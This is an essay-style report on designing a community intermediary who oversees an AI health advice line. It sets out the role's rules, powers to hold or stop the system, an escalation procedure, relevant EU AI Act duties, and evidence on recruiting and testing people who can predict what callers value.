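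Judging interpreters by results also makes them less predictable. CHIA discusses the case of a patient who says, "Don't tell the doctor what I just told you!" The interpreter's options range from staying silent to telling the doctor without the patient's knowledge. Two conscientious interpreters could choose differently, and the patient would not know in advance what hers would do. An experienced profession may be able to tolerate this, but an authority creating a new job has more reason to put the main rules in writing.

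### A role description for the advice line

The authority could adopt the conduit's rule for quotations, let the intermediary explain as a broker would, and replace advocacy with a right to object openly. A written role description might contain the following rules:

1. The intermediary quotes callers and relatives in the original language with a full translation, identifies who is speaking, and leaves in any anger or insults. The same rule applies to the overseers' replies.
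2. If a message is unclear, the intermediary asks the person what they meant before explaining it to anyone else.
3. The intermediary may explain words, customs or expectations in a separate, signed note. The note must give the basis for the explanation (this caller, other callers or the intermediary's own experience) and mention any disagreement within the community.
4. When reporting a pattern, the intermediary states how many conversations they read, how they chose them and how many fit the pattern. They quote some that fit and some that do not.
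5. The intermediary may object to an answer or a rule at any time, in a message that begins "In my own view". They must object the same day if an answer could lead to serious harm and nobody is dealing with it. They always state whether the caller agrees, disagrees or has not given a view.
6. The intermediary may ask for someone else to deliver grave news.
7. The intermediary never decides what medical advice a caller receives, whether a caller hears about a risk, whether a relative may speak for a caller, or whose values the system should follow.

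Under these rules, the report on the son's complaint would start with his sentence in both languages. A note would add that he meant the word "cancer", that many families in the intermediary's experience want a relative to hear such news first, and that some older people would rather hear it themselves. The intermediary might then write, "In my view, the system should ask callers how they want to hear about serious risks. I have not spoken to his mother."

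The third rule addresses Verrept's finding that brokers sometimes overstate the role of culture. Intermediaries who follow it can still be wrong about the community, but the overseers can see how much evidence there is for each explanation.

The first rule is the most open to dispute because it requires a full translation of the overseers' replies too, which rules out the softening that some of the German mediators consider part of their job. One of them had to tell a mother that her child would not live much longer, and he saw it as his job to tell her in a way she could bear. Banning softening could cause distress that a good mediator would have prevented.

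The ban matters less on the advice line, because the system has usually answered the caller before the intermediary reads the conversation. An intermediary who wants gentler answers has to persuade the overseers anyway. The ban matters more when the intermediary phones a caller to pass on a reply. If the overseers permit it, the intermediary can first ask the caller how much she wants to hear and who should be with her, so that the caller makes those decisions.

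### Signs that people misunderstand the role

The requests people make of an intermediary often show what they think the role is for. Some of the Australian interpreters reported that patients or relatives expected them to be "on their side" because they shared a background. Health staff also ask interpreters to take on other tasks. CHIA advises hospitals not to ask interpreters to take a patient's history to save time, and Bhalla and colleagues mention staff who want interpreters to phone patients and check on them.

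Another sign is that listeners lose track of who is speaking. When a Deaf client swore, the health professional thought the Australian interpreter was the aggressive one, even though the interpreter had explained the role. In the German allergy example, the explanation took so long that the doctor seemed to wonder whether the mediator was manipulating the conversation. Another mediator sometimes adds "it will be fine" after bad news. She is honest with the doctor and always says that she has added it, but the patient may still take the reassurance for a medical opinion.

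The same confusion is likely when one person has two jobs. CHIA asks bilingual staff to make clear when they are interpreting and when they have gone back to their usual work. If a nurse served as the advice line's intermediary, callers could easily mistake her explanation of a reply for her own medical advice.

The Australian survey is better evidence of the kinds of confusion than of their frequency, because it reached about 5 per cent of the country's interpreters and recorded patients' expectations only as interpreters saw them. On the advice line, the authority could look for overseers who quote the intermediary's explanations as if callers had written them, and for callers who ask the intermediary whether a symptom is serious. It could also give overseers, callers and the intermediary the same few cases and ask each what the intermediary should do. This could show, before a real dispute,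 whether overseers expect a translator while callers expect an ally.

Some evidence suggests that a clear role helps interpreters. *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations*, a review, cites American research in which 51 per cent of interpreters who felt clear about their role thought that discussions went well, compared with 11 per cent of the others. But the interpreters were judging their own discussions, and discussions that go well may also make interpreters feel surer of their role.

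An interpreter may know what to do but lack the power to make anyone act. A mentally ill patient told one of the Australian interpreters that he was throwing his medication down the toilet. The doctor was busy with other patients, so the interpreter told the supervisor of the hospital's interpreting team, who did nothing. Within three or four weeks, the patient tried to murder his family. Nobody can know whether a prompt response would have prevented the attack.

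## Giving the intermediary authority over the AI system

The Australian interpreter passed the warning on but had no power to do more when the supervisor ignored it. An authority that wants to avoid this can give its intermediary one or more of five powers: to comment on the system's answers, demand a reasoned reply from the overseers, hold one answer until a clinician has looked at it, suspend one function (such as naming possible diseases), or stop the whole system.

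| Power | Knowledge it needs | Time it needs | Protection it needs | Cost when used wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | What callers said, and how many said it | Reading time only | No punishment for unwelcome reports | Overseers start to ignore the reports |
| Demand a reasoned reply | Which answer or rule is at fault, and why | Hours of the overseers' week | A record that managers cannot delete | Trivial objections crowd out serious ones |
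| Hold one answer | Whether this answer could harm this caller | Minutes, with a clinician on duty | No blame for a mistaken hold made in good faith | A caller with an urgent illness waits |
| Suspend one function | Whether the harm is a pattern, and what callers will get instead | Hours or days | The backing of a named senior official | Every caller loses a useful kind of answer |
| Stop the system | Whether the harm is widespread, and where else callers can turn | Minutes in an emergency | The same treatment as someone who wrongly leaves it running | Callers get no advice at all |

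### Comments that nobody has to answer

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina that predicts which emergency patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A nurse in another part of the hospital watches the predictions on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The nurse's role is mostly advisory, and the doctor decides whether to treat the patients.

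*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven doctors. Doctors said that a call from a person got their attention, while they often ignored automatic alerts. But when the system rated a patient high-risk and he looked well, doctors asked the nurses why, and the nurses could not tell them because the model's output does not include reasons. Nurses who felt unsure sometimes waited for more test results before calling, which left less time to act on the early warning.

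One nurse said she did not argue with doctors who were not worried about sepsis, because they had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. Deferring in this way is reasonable for a medical question, but it would be a poor habit for the advice-line intermediary, who may know something about callers that the overseers do not.

The nurses also had to manage the doctors. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and mentioned details from the patient's chart to show that they had prepared. Elish and Watkins argue in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) that nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued. An authority that only lets its intermediary comment should expect to pay for many hours of this kind of tactful persuasion. The interviews cover only one hospital, though, and four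 of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme.

Comments failed much more seriously in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, according to The Canberra Times, the scheme unlawfully claimed $2 billion from 433,000 welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with a fortnightly average of their annual tax data. This method was far simpler than modern AI. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without work. Their average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

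Staff saw the mistake early. Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023) lists many of their warnings. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and a help desk that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she emailed the head of the department. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the royal commission that staff had no training in reviewing the averaged debts, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023).

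Seniority did not help much either. In January 2015 a manager in the Department of Social Services told the department behind the proposal that it was inaccurate and probably unlawful. Tenille Collins, who had expressed reservations in 2014, testified that a deputy secretary repeatedly threatened her job. Johnson (2023) reports that many staff would only write to the commission anonymously because they feared repercussions. An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, in workplaces that discouraged openness and courage.

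Robodebt was mainly a dispute about law and arithmetic, which should be easier to settle than a dispute about values. The warnings were specific and correct, and some came from people with the right expertise. But the staff had no way to make anyone respond, and no protection from managers who did not want to hear the warnings.

### The right to a reasoned reply

An intermediary who is entitled only to a meeting has less authority than one who is entitled to a reply. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, describes how UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and alerts nurses to changes. The nurses' union contract let them request a formal discussion before the launch. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to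 alerts. Although Beebe says managers had few clear answers and saw the nurses as resistant to technology, the hospital went ahead with the launch.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers have constructive processes for reviewing and responding to staff feedback, but set no deadline. It was stricter about legal advice, recommending that an agency that receives draft advice obtain a final version within three months or record why it decided not to. A similar rule would work well for an intermediary's objections, because overseers could still disagree but could not ignore an inconvenient objection indefinitely.

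But three months is too long for a system in daily use. If the advice line handles 2,000 conversations a week, about 26,000 callers could receive the disputed kind of answer before the overseers had to respond. Having to reply to every objection can also overwhelm the overseers. Ten objections a week at two hours each would take half of one overseer's working week, so the intermediary should combine complaints about the same problem, as the Duke nurses did with their calls.

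### When to override the system

The power to hold an answer is useful only if the intermediary can tell a bad answer from a good one. Scientific American describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, did this when an AI sepsis alert led the charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused the order. A doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

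Hart had examined the patient, had years of nursing experience, and happened to have a doctor within earshot. The advice-line intermediary may have none of these advantages when the question is medical.

A case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that overrides help when people know something the system does not. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, using an algorithm's risk score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers and would have been 20 under the algorithm. In interviews, the workers said they looked at a family's whole situation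 and corrected for limits they knew the algorithm had.

A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, and the accuracy results were more mixed. But Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a similar result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores, the workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

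People who know less about a system may trust it too much. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise research by Chinasa Okolo and colleagues, from before large language models, in which Indian community health workers often treated AI outputs as infallible. In a later study by Okolo's group, many workers misread even simple visual explanations of the AI's predictions, so adding explanations would not necessarily have helped. Sehgal and colleagues also showed a training chatbot to 20 such workers in Rajasthan. Several suggested playing its voice to clients' family members, which would mean using a practice tool to persuade people. An intermediary who believes the system is always right could easily use it to persuade a caller's son in the same way.

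The opposite problem appeared in a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI tool. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the officer's notes during each visit and showed a red alert if it classified something in them as wrong or harmful.

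Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that the AI reduced treatment failure, though officers who had it wrote better notes and treatment plans.

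The officers' response to the alerts may be part of the reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 71.6 per cent of these decisions unjustified. Nobody had required the officers to follow the advice or rewarded them for it, and they mostly seem to have used it too little, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Following all of the advice would also have been risky, because the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

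Telling people to trust AI more, or less, is therefore poor guidance. The advice-line intermediary should usually defer to the system or a clinician on whether three weeks of bleeding is urgent, especially since current models are much better than GPT-4o. The intermediary has better grounds to object if the answer uses a word that callers find threatening or assumes that the caller can travel to a clinic alone. If the intermediary holds an answer, it should go to a clinician. The intermediary should not rewrite it, because the role description bars them from deciding what medical advice a caller receives.

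The harm from holding an answer depends on which part is delayed. The woman with blood in her stool should see a doctor within two weeks, and the system can tell her that at once while a clinician takes a few hours to work out how to explain why. A caller with crushing chest pain needs the whole answer immediately.

### Suspending a function or stopping the system

Suspending a function affects people the intermediary has never heard from. Suppose the intermediary stops the advice line from naming possible diseases for a week. Of 2,000 callers, 100 have symptoms that need a prompt appointment, and ten of them put it off because the vaguer answer sounds less serious. The suspension also keeps 60 callers from being frightened. Weighing ten delayed appointments against 60 frightened callers requires a value judgment, which the intermediary should not make alone. A suspension is much easier to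 justify if the system is giving dangerous advice, because overseers and callers both want that to stop.

Suspending the system is also less disruptive if callers have something else to use. UC Davis Health dropped BioButton after about a year and lost little, because it had kept its existing monitors running throughout. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors. An advice line that has replaced all its phone nurses has no fallback, so its overseers will be reluctant to switch the system off. The authority should arrange a basic alternative, such as a recorded message and a nurse who calls back, before it gives anyone the power to stop the system.

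### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who co-wrote the Duke study, argues that the people nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. They have limited control over the system but bear responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

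One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. The pilots were easy to blame, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Some hospital staff worry about being in a similar position. In the early days of Sepsis Watch, some doctors told nurses they feared malpractice suits if they declined to treat a patient after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, but hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one. The nurses there have no power to change the threshold that triggers the alerts.

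An advice-line intermediary could also be blamed for harm they could not have prevented. Suppose the system tells a man having a stroke to lie down, and he dies. The authority might announce that a trained intermediary reviews the system's conversations, even though that person reads only 20 of the 2,000 each week and had never seen his. Giving the intermediary more power could make this worse, because people would ask why someone with a stop button did not press it, even though they might have lost their job for doing so. The authority should keep a log of what the intermediary could see, what they reported and how the overseers responded, and it should judge the intermediary only on conversations they had read or warnings they had received.

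### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its oversight duties on companies and organisations, and contains little about what the individual overseer must do. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its outputs and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

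Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. An intermediary who can only comment would probably not satisfy Article 26, so the deployer would still need an overseer with the power to intervene.

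Neither article requires overseers to know what affected people value. A deployer could read "competence" to include such knowledge or to mean only technical and professional skill. The protection of fundamental rights covers some differences in values, such as those over privacy or discrimination, but offers little help in deciding whether a son should hear a diagnosis before his mother does. Article 27 comes closer by requiring public bodies and some other deployers to identify the groups a high-risk system is likely to affect and the harms it could cause them. It does not require deployers to ask those groups which outcomes they would consider harmful.

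These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. The list includes emergency patient triage but not general health information, so the advice line's status would depend on what it does.

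### An escalation rule for the advice line

The authority could let the intermediary act first when an answer may be dangerous, with the overseers deciding afterwards. If the dispute is about values, the system would carry on as before until the overseers reply, because the intermediary may be wrong about what callers want. The deadlines below are judgements, and the authority should adjust them to suit its staffing and number of callers.

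1. If an answer could lead to serious harm, the intermediary phones the clinician on duty immediately. The clinician contacts the caller within an hour, or calls an ambulance if the danger cannot wait.
2. The intermediary may hold the explanation in a non-urgent answer for up to four hours, but never the advice on what to do or how soon. A clinician decides whether to change the explanation. If nobody decides in time, the system sends the original.
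3. If several conversations show the same dangerous fault, the intermediary may suspend that function and switch callers to the fallback. The overseers decide within 24 hours whether to restore it. Until they do, it stays off.
4. If the danger affects the whole system, the intermediary asks the duty clinician to stop it. If the clinician does not answer within 15 minutes, the intermediary may stop it.
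5. An objection over values gets a written reply within five working days. The overseers accept it, reject it with reasons, or name the evidence they need and the date by which they will decide. If they miss a deadline, the objection goes to the authority's medical director, who has another five days.
6. If the intermediary and the overseers still disagree, each caller decides for herself wherever the system can offer a choice. Where one rule has to apply to everyone, a panel of people who use the advice line chooses among the options that the overseers consider medically safe, within 30 days.
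7. The authority may not punish the intermediary for using these powers in good faith, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. An official outside the overseers' chain of command hears any complaint about this.

The sixth rule is the hardest to defend. Overseers have a good claim to the final decision because they answer for the medical consequences. The intermediary knows the callers better, but the callers didn't choose anyone to speak for them. A panel has a better claim than either to say what callers want, though confident relatives could dominate it. Sending the dispute to an outside regulator would be simpler, but outside bodies can fail too. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes the commissioner's dismay that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other watchdogs had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

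Overseers could also get around the panel by calling every value question a safety question. They might say that softer wording is unsafe because fewer patients will book an appointment. This could be true, so the rule should let them argue it but require evidence, such as booking figures.

In the son's case, the intermediary objects that the system mentions cancer to callers without asking how they want to hear about serious risks. The overseers have a week to reply. If they reject the objection because patients have a right to know, the intermediary can answer that a caller who chooses to hear the explanation from a doctor still has that right. Under the sixth rule, the system would then offer callers that choice. If the overseers believe that asking would discourage callers from booking, they have to show the panel why.

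## Choosing people who know what the community values

An intermediary who can hold answers and object to rules will do harm if they are wrong about what callers want. Most candidates will say they know their community, and many will believe it. Medical researchers have tested this kind of knowledge among close relatives, who should be better at it than almost anyone.

### Predicting the wishes of a relative

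When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors in most American states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients about hypothetical cases, such as whether they would want to be revived if their heart stopped while they were in a coma, and separately ask the surrogates to guess the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin.

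Newer research gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent. For *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), 667 people over 50 in Switzerland answered questions about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80 per cent felt they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but 42 per cent were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die. The most confident people gave about 0.7 more exact answers out of 11 than the least confident, which is far too small a difference to base hiring on.

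Even these figures overstate the surrogates' skill, because guessing is easy when nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" every time would have been correct in 97.5 per cent of pairs. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it.

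Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both scores are above 68 per cent, probably because these cases were easier. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used Swiss survey data to predict whether people would want resuscitation. Its models were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time and were more accurate than the people's partners. But predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation would have been right 63 per cent of the time in Meier and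 colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey programme.

So decades of living with someone may add little to a good guess about what most people want. The advice-line intermediary's job is easier in one way, because the overseers mainly need to know how many callers, and which ones, would object to an answer. But the intermediary has never met most of the callers. Nearly all of this research concerns decisions about dying, though, and people may be better at predicting whether a neighbour would find a sentence rude.

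### Does talking about it help?

The 2006 review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate. Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful, citing five articles in which some form of planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one, a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct guess were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail. But families that have such talks may understand each other better to begin with. A study of 2,750 pairs in the same review found that surrogates were less often unsure when patients had discussed their wishes, but made just as many mistakes.

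The content of a conversation may matter more than whether people have one. In a trial with only 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted what the other person in the pair would want, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an intermediary should show callers real answers from the system instead of asking whether they like "direct" advice.

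Personal experience can also mislead. In the 1998 study, surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of other surrogates of guessing correctly. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A candidate who nursed her father through bowel cancer would impress most interview panels, but she might assume that every family wants what hers wanted.

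### What neighbours and leaders know

Aid programmes often ask villagers or their leaders which households are poor, assuming that people in a small community know each other's circumstances. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, tested this in Central Java and found little evidence that villagers know who has recently fallen on hard times. In an earlier account of the work, *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, Trachtman reports that the 300 participating families lived in communities of 50 to 70 households and said they knew, on average, 13 of 20 randomly chosen families very well. When the researchers asked whether particular families had suffered a recent shock, such as a bad harvest or a death, participants said they did not know in 43 per cent of cases, and their answers in the other cases were no better than chance.

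Leaders may know somewhat more. In *Perceived Need and Measured Well-Being*, Ranucci, Abay and Tiberti (2025) compared rankings of households with survey data on the households' spending and assets, using about 20 households in each of many Ethiopian villages. The correlation with total spending, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, was 0.32 for a group of six community leaders, 0.24 for other villagers and 0.17 for households ranking themselves. Combining all three rankings did not improve the correlation with spending, but it raised the correlation with assets to 0.42, from 0.36 for the leaders alone. Including the households' own rankings helped even though they were the least accurate. Neighbours in cities may know even less. Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix (2024) found that rankings from neighbours in urban Côte d'Ivoire were often incomplete.

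None of these studies asked villagers to predict what their neighbours thought was right, and a villager could easily know a neighbour's values but not their circumstances, or the reverse. A farmer might hide a failed harvest but argue about religion in the market every week. A woman whose poverty is obvious to the whole village may never have told anyone how she would want to hear that she has cancer. The studies give an authority a reason to doubt a village leader who says he knows everyone, but they cannot show how well he would predict callers' objections.

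### Why a shared language or ethnicity is not enough

A person hired because they speak the callers' language may not know what the callers' community values. Social media companies face a similar problem when they hire people to decide which posts to remove. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a 2025 report by Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and found that users experienced it differently and inconsistently. One approach it describes covers a single language across several countries.

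Matching reviewers to communities by language alone can be crude, as Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua, Kiswahili and Tamil each show. Maghrebi Arabic is a group of dialects with about 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). A company that advertises for an Arabic speaker could hire someone from Baghdad who cannot follow a joke from Casablanca. Quechua also has very different varieties. A Kenyan reviewer may speak excellent Kiswahili and still miss what a Tanzanian election slogan refers to, while Tamil speakers in India and Sri Lanka have lived through very different politics, including a civil war in Sri Lanka. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in these four languages, reports that automated moderation struggles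 with them too.

The authority should therefore match candidates to callers by at least dialect and country. But this mostly helps the intermediary understand what callers say. It does not show that the intermediary shares or can predict their values, and Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey found wide disagreement within every country.

A familiar voice can also make people less careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural India four versions of a chatbot with the same health content. The workers liked the version that told stories about other health workers best, but they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the formal voice of the health department least, and it made them more likely to stop and check. People may react differently to a human intermediary, but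 overseers could also trust a confident account from "one of the community" when it is wrong.

### Reporting disagreement

Even an intermediary who predicts the majority perfectly can mislead the overseers by leaving out everyone else. Suppose 50 people judge an answer that names cancer. The 30 who find it acceptable include 17 of the 20 people under age 50, but only 13 of the 30 older people. The intermediary could truthfully report that most of the community accepts the answer, even though most of the older people, who are more likely to get such an answer, object to it.

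The intermediary should report the spread of views, with separate figures for age and sex, and for class and religion where these matter. A daughter-in-law may want privacy from the relatives who speak for her, and a labourer paid by the day may care more about losing a day's wages than about how gently the system's advice to see a doctor is worded. If only three of the 50 belong to a minority religion, their answers are weak evidence of what its other members think, and publishing them could reveal who said what. The authority should seek out more members of such groups before drawing conclusions about them.

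A candidate who says "our people never talk about death" may be less useful than one who can explain which people do talk about it, and with whom.

### Ways of recruiting

The overseers could appoint someone. This is quick and lets them check the candidate's skills, but they will tend to choose people they already know or find easy to work with. Such people may hold views unusually close to the overseers' own.

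An election gives the intermediary a better claim to speak for the community. But it mostly tests popularity, and the winner may feel bound to repeat supporters' views or may favour their own associates. Large families and confident speakers have an advantage, and people who are ashamed to discuss illness are unlikely to campaign on it.

Drawing lots prevents both the overseers and local leaders from picking a favourite. A lottery among all residents would often choose someone who could not do the job, so it makes sense only among people who have already shown they can do it.

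An open advertisement reaches people whom neither the overseers nor the leaders would have thought of, and its wording affects who applies. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of wording in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, when Zambia recruited for a new community health post in 48 districts. The job was the same everywhere, but the advertisement stressed the chance of a career in half of the districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the others.

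Applicants who responded to the career advertisement cared somewhat less about helping others on average, but only because the less talented ones did. The additional talented applicants it attracted were just as public-spirited, and they got the jobs. The health workers recruited with the career advertisement made 29 per cent more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25 per cent lower.

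The experiment is a good reason not to hide a job's pay and prospects in order to attract selfless applicants. But it did not measure whether the recruits knew what their communities valued, and recruits who visit more homes may not report accurately what people there think. A career-minded intermediary might also be more reluctant to annoy the overseers.

For the advice line, the authority could openly advertise the post and its pay and prospects, test every applicant who meets the language requirements, and draw lots among those whose scores are too close to separate.

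### A selection test

The authority first recruits 50 community members, mostly at random, and shows each 20 real answers from the system. Each member says whether each answer would be acceptable to receive, which gives 1,000 judgements. The candidates then read the same answers and a short description of each member, which gives age, sex, religion, work and who they live with, but no name. From these, the candidates predict all 1,000 judgements.

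Suppose 40 of the 50 members accept each of 12 answers, 30 accept each of another five, and only 15 accept each of the last three. Someone who predicts the majority view on every answer gets 12 × 40 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 35 = 735 judgements right. The authority can score a candidate who gets *C* right by how much of the remaining gap they close:

score = (*C* − 735) / (1,000 − 735)

| Who predicts | Minority judgements found | Majority judgements missed | Total right | Score |
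|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always guesses the majority view | 0 | 0 | 735 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 60 | 95 | 700 | −0.13 |
| Candidate B | 120 | 75 | 780 | 0.17 |

Candidate A would have done better by ignoring the descriptions and guessing the majority view each time, even though A's 70 per cent accuracy is slightly above the 68 per cent that relatives achieved. Candidate B has some knowledge of who disagrees with the majority.

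This standard is harsh because the majority views come from a survey that the candidates have not seen. A candidate who knew the majority view on every answer and nothing else would score zero, yet would be very useful next month, when the system gives answers that nobody has surveyed. The authority should also ask the candidates and the overseers to estimate how many of the 50 members accept each answer. If the overseers' estimates are off by 12 members on average and a candidate's by five, the candidate can teach the overseers something about the community's views.

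With only twenty answers, luck can greatly affect a candidate's score, especially if three or four answers concern an illness the candidate knows well. Finalists should therefore repeat the test with new answers and new members. The authority should also ask some members to judge the same answers again a month later. If they give the same judgements only 85 per cent of the time, a candidate who scores 78 per cent is close to the highest score that can reasonably be expected. Candidates also need a separate language test, because a high score does not show that they can translate accurately.

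A language model could also take the test. If it did as well as B, the authority would need another reason to hire a person, such as callers being willing to tell a neighbour things they would not type into an advice line. B still gets 220 of the 1,000 judgements wrong, so B should ask the 62-year-old woman how she wants to hear bad news rather than predict her preference.

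## Handling divided loyalty: employer, pay and confidentiality

Suppose the authority hires Candidate B. B depends on the authority for a salary and a good evaluation, and on callers for anything worth reporting. A caller may say that she has stopped taking her tablets because of something the advice line told her, and beg B not to mention it. The overseers would say they pay B to find this out. *Divided loyalty* is this conflict between an intermediary's duties to the employer and to the community.

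The overseers can withhold a bonus or let B's contract lapse, which B would notice at once, while callers can only stop confiding in B, which might take months to show. An intermediary who wants to keep the job will therefore be tempted to please the overseers first, as the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's interviews pleased their employers first.

### Lackey or liberator

Community health workers have faced this problem for decades. In the late 1970s, David Werner asked in *The Village Health Worker* whether they were "lackeys" of the health system or "liberators" of their neighbours. He had spent 12 years helping villagers in western Mexico run their own health programme, and he and his co-workers had visited nearly 40 rural health projects in nine Latin American countries.

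Werner placed the projects on a scale from "community supportive" to "community oppressive". In the most supportive projects, health workers learned a wide range of skills and their supervisors respected their judgement. In the most oppressive, workers followed a fixed list of instructions and spent much of their time filling in forms. He concluded that the planners' attitudes explained this difference better than the workers' ability, local conditions or funding. The supportive projects were mostly small and independent of the government.

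These are the impressions of a campaigner with a programme of his own, and he did not compare the villagers' health. But he noticed that an employer can keep a worker quiet by narrowing the job and filling the day with paperwork, without ordering silence. If the advice-line intermediary had to score 150 conversations a week against the authority's checklist, they would have little time to ask callers about anything it leaves out.

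Hodgins and colleagues returned to Werner's question in 2021, in the first of 11 papers on large community health worker programmes. They write that most national programmes have chosen the narrower job of delivering services, though many still expect workers to act as intermediaries. Governments also tend to add tasks. Ethiopia's health extension workers started with duties in 16 programmes and later received more, so some of the work inevitably suffered.

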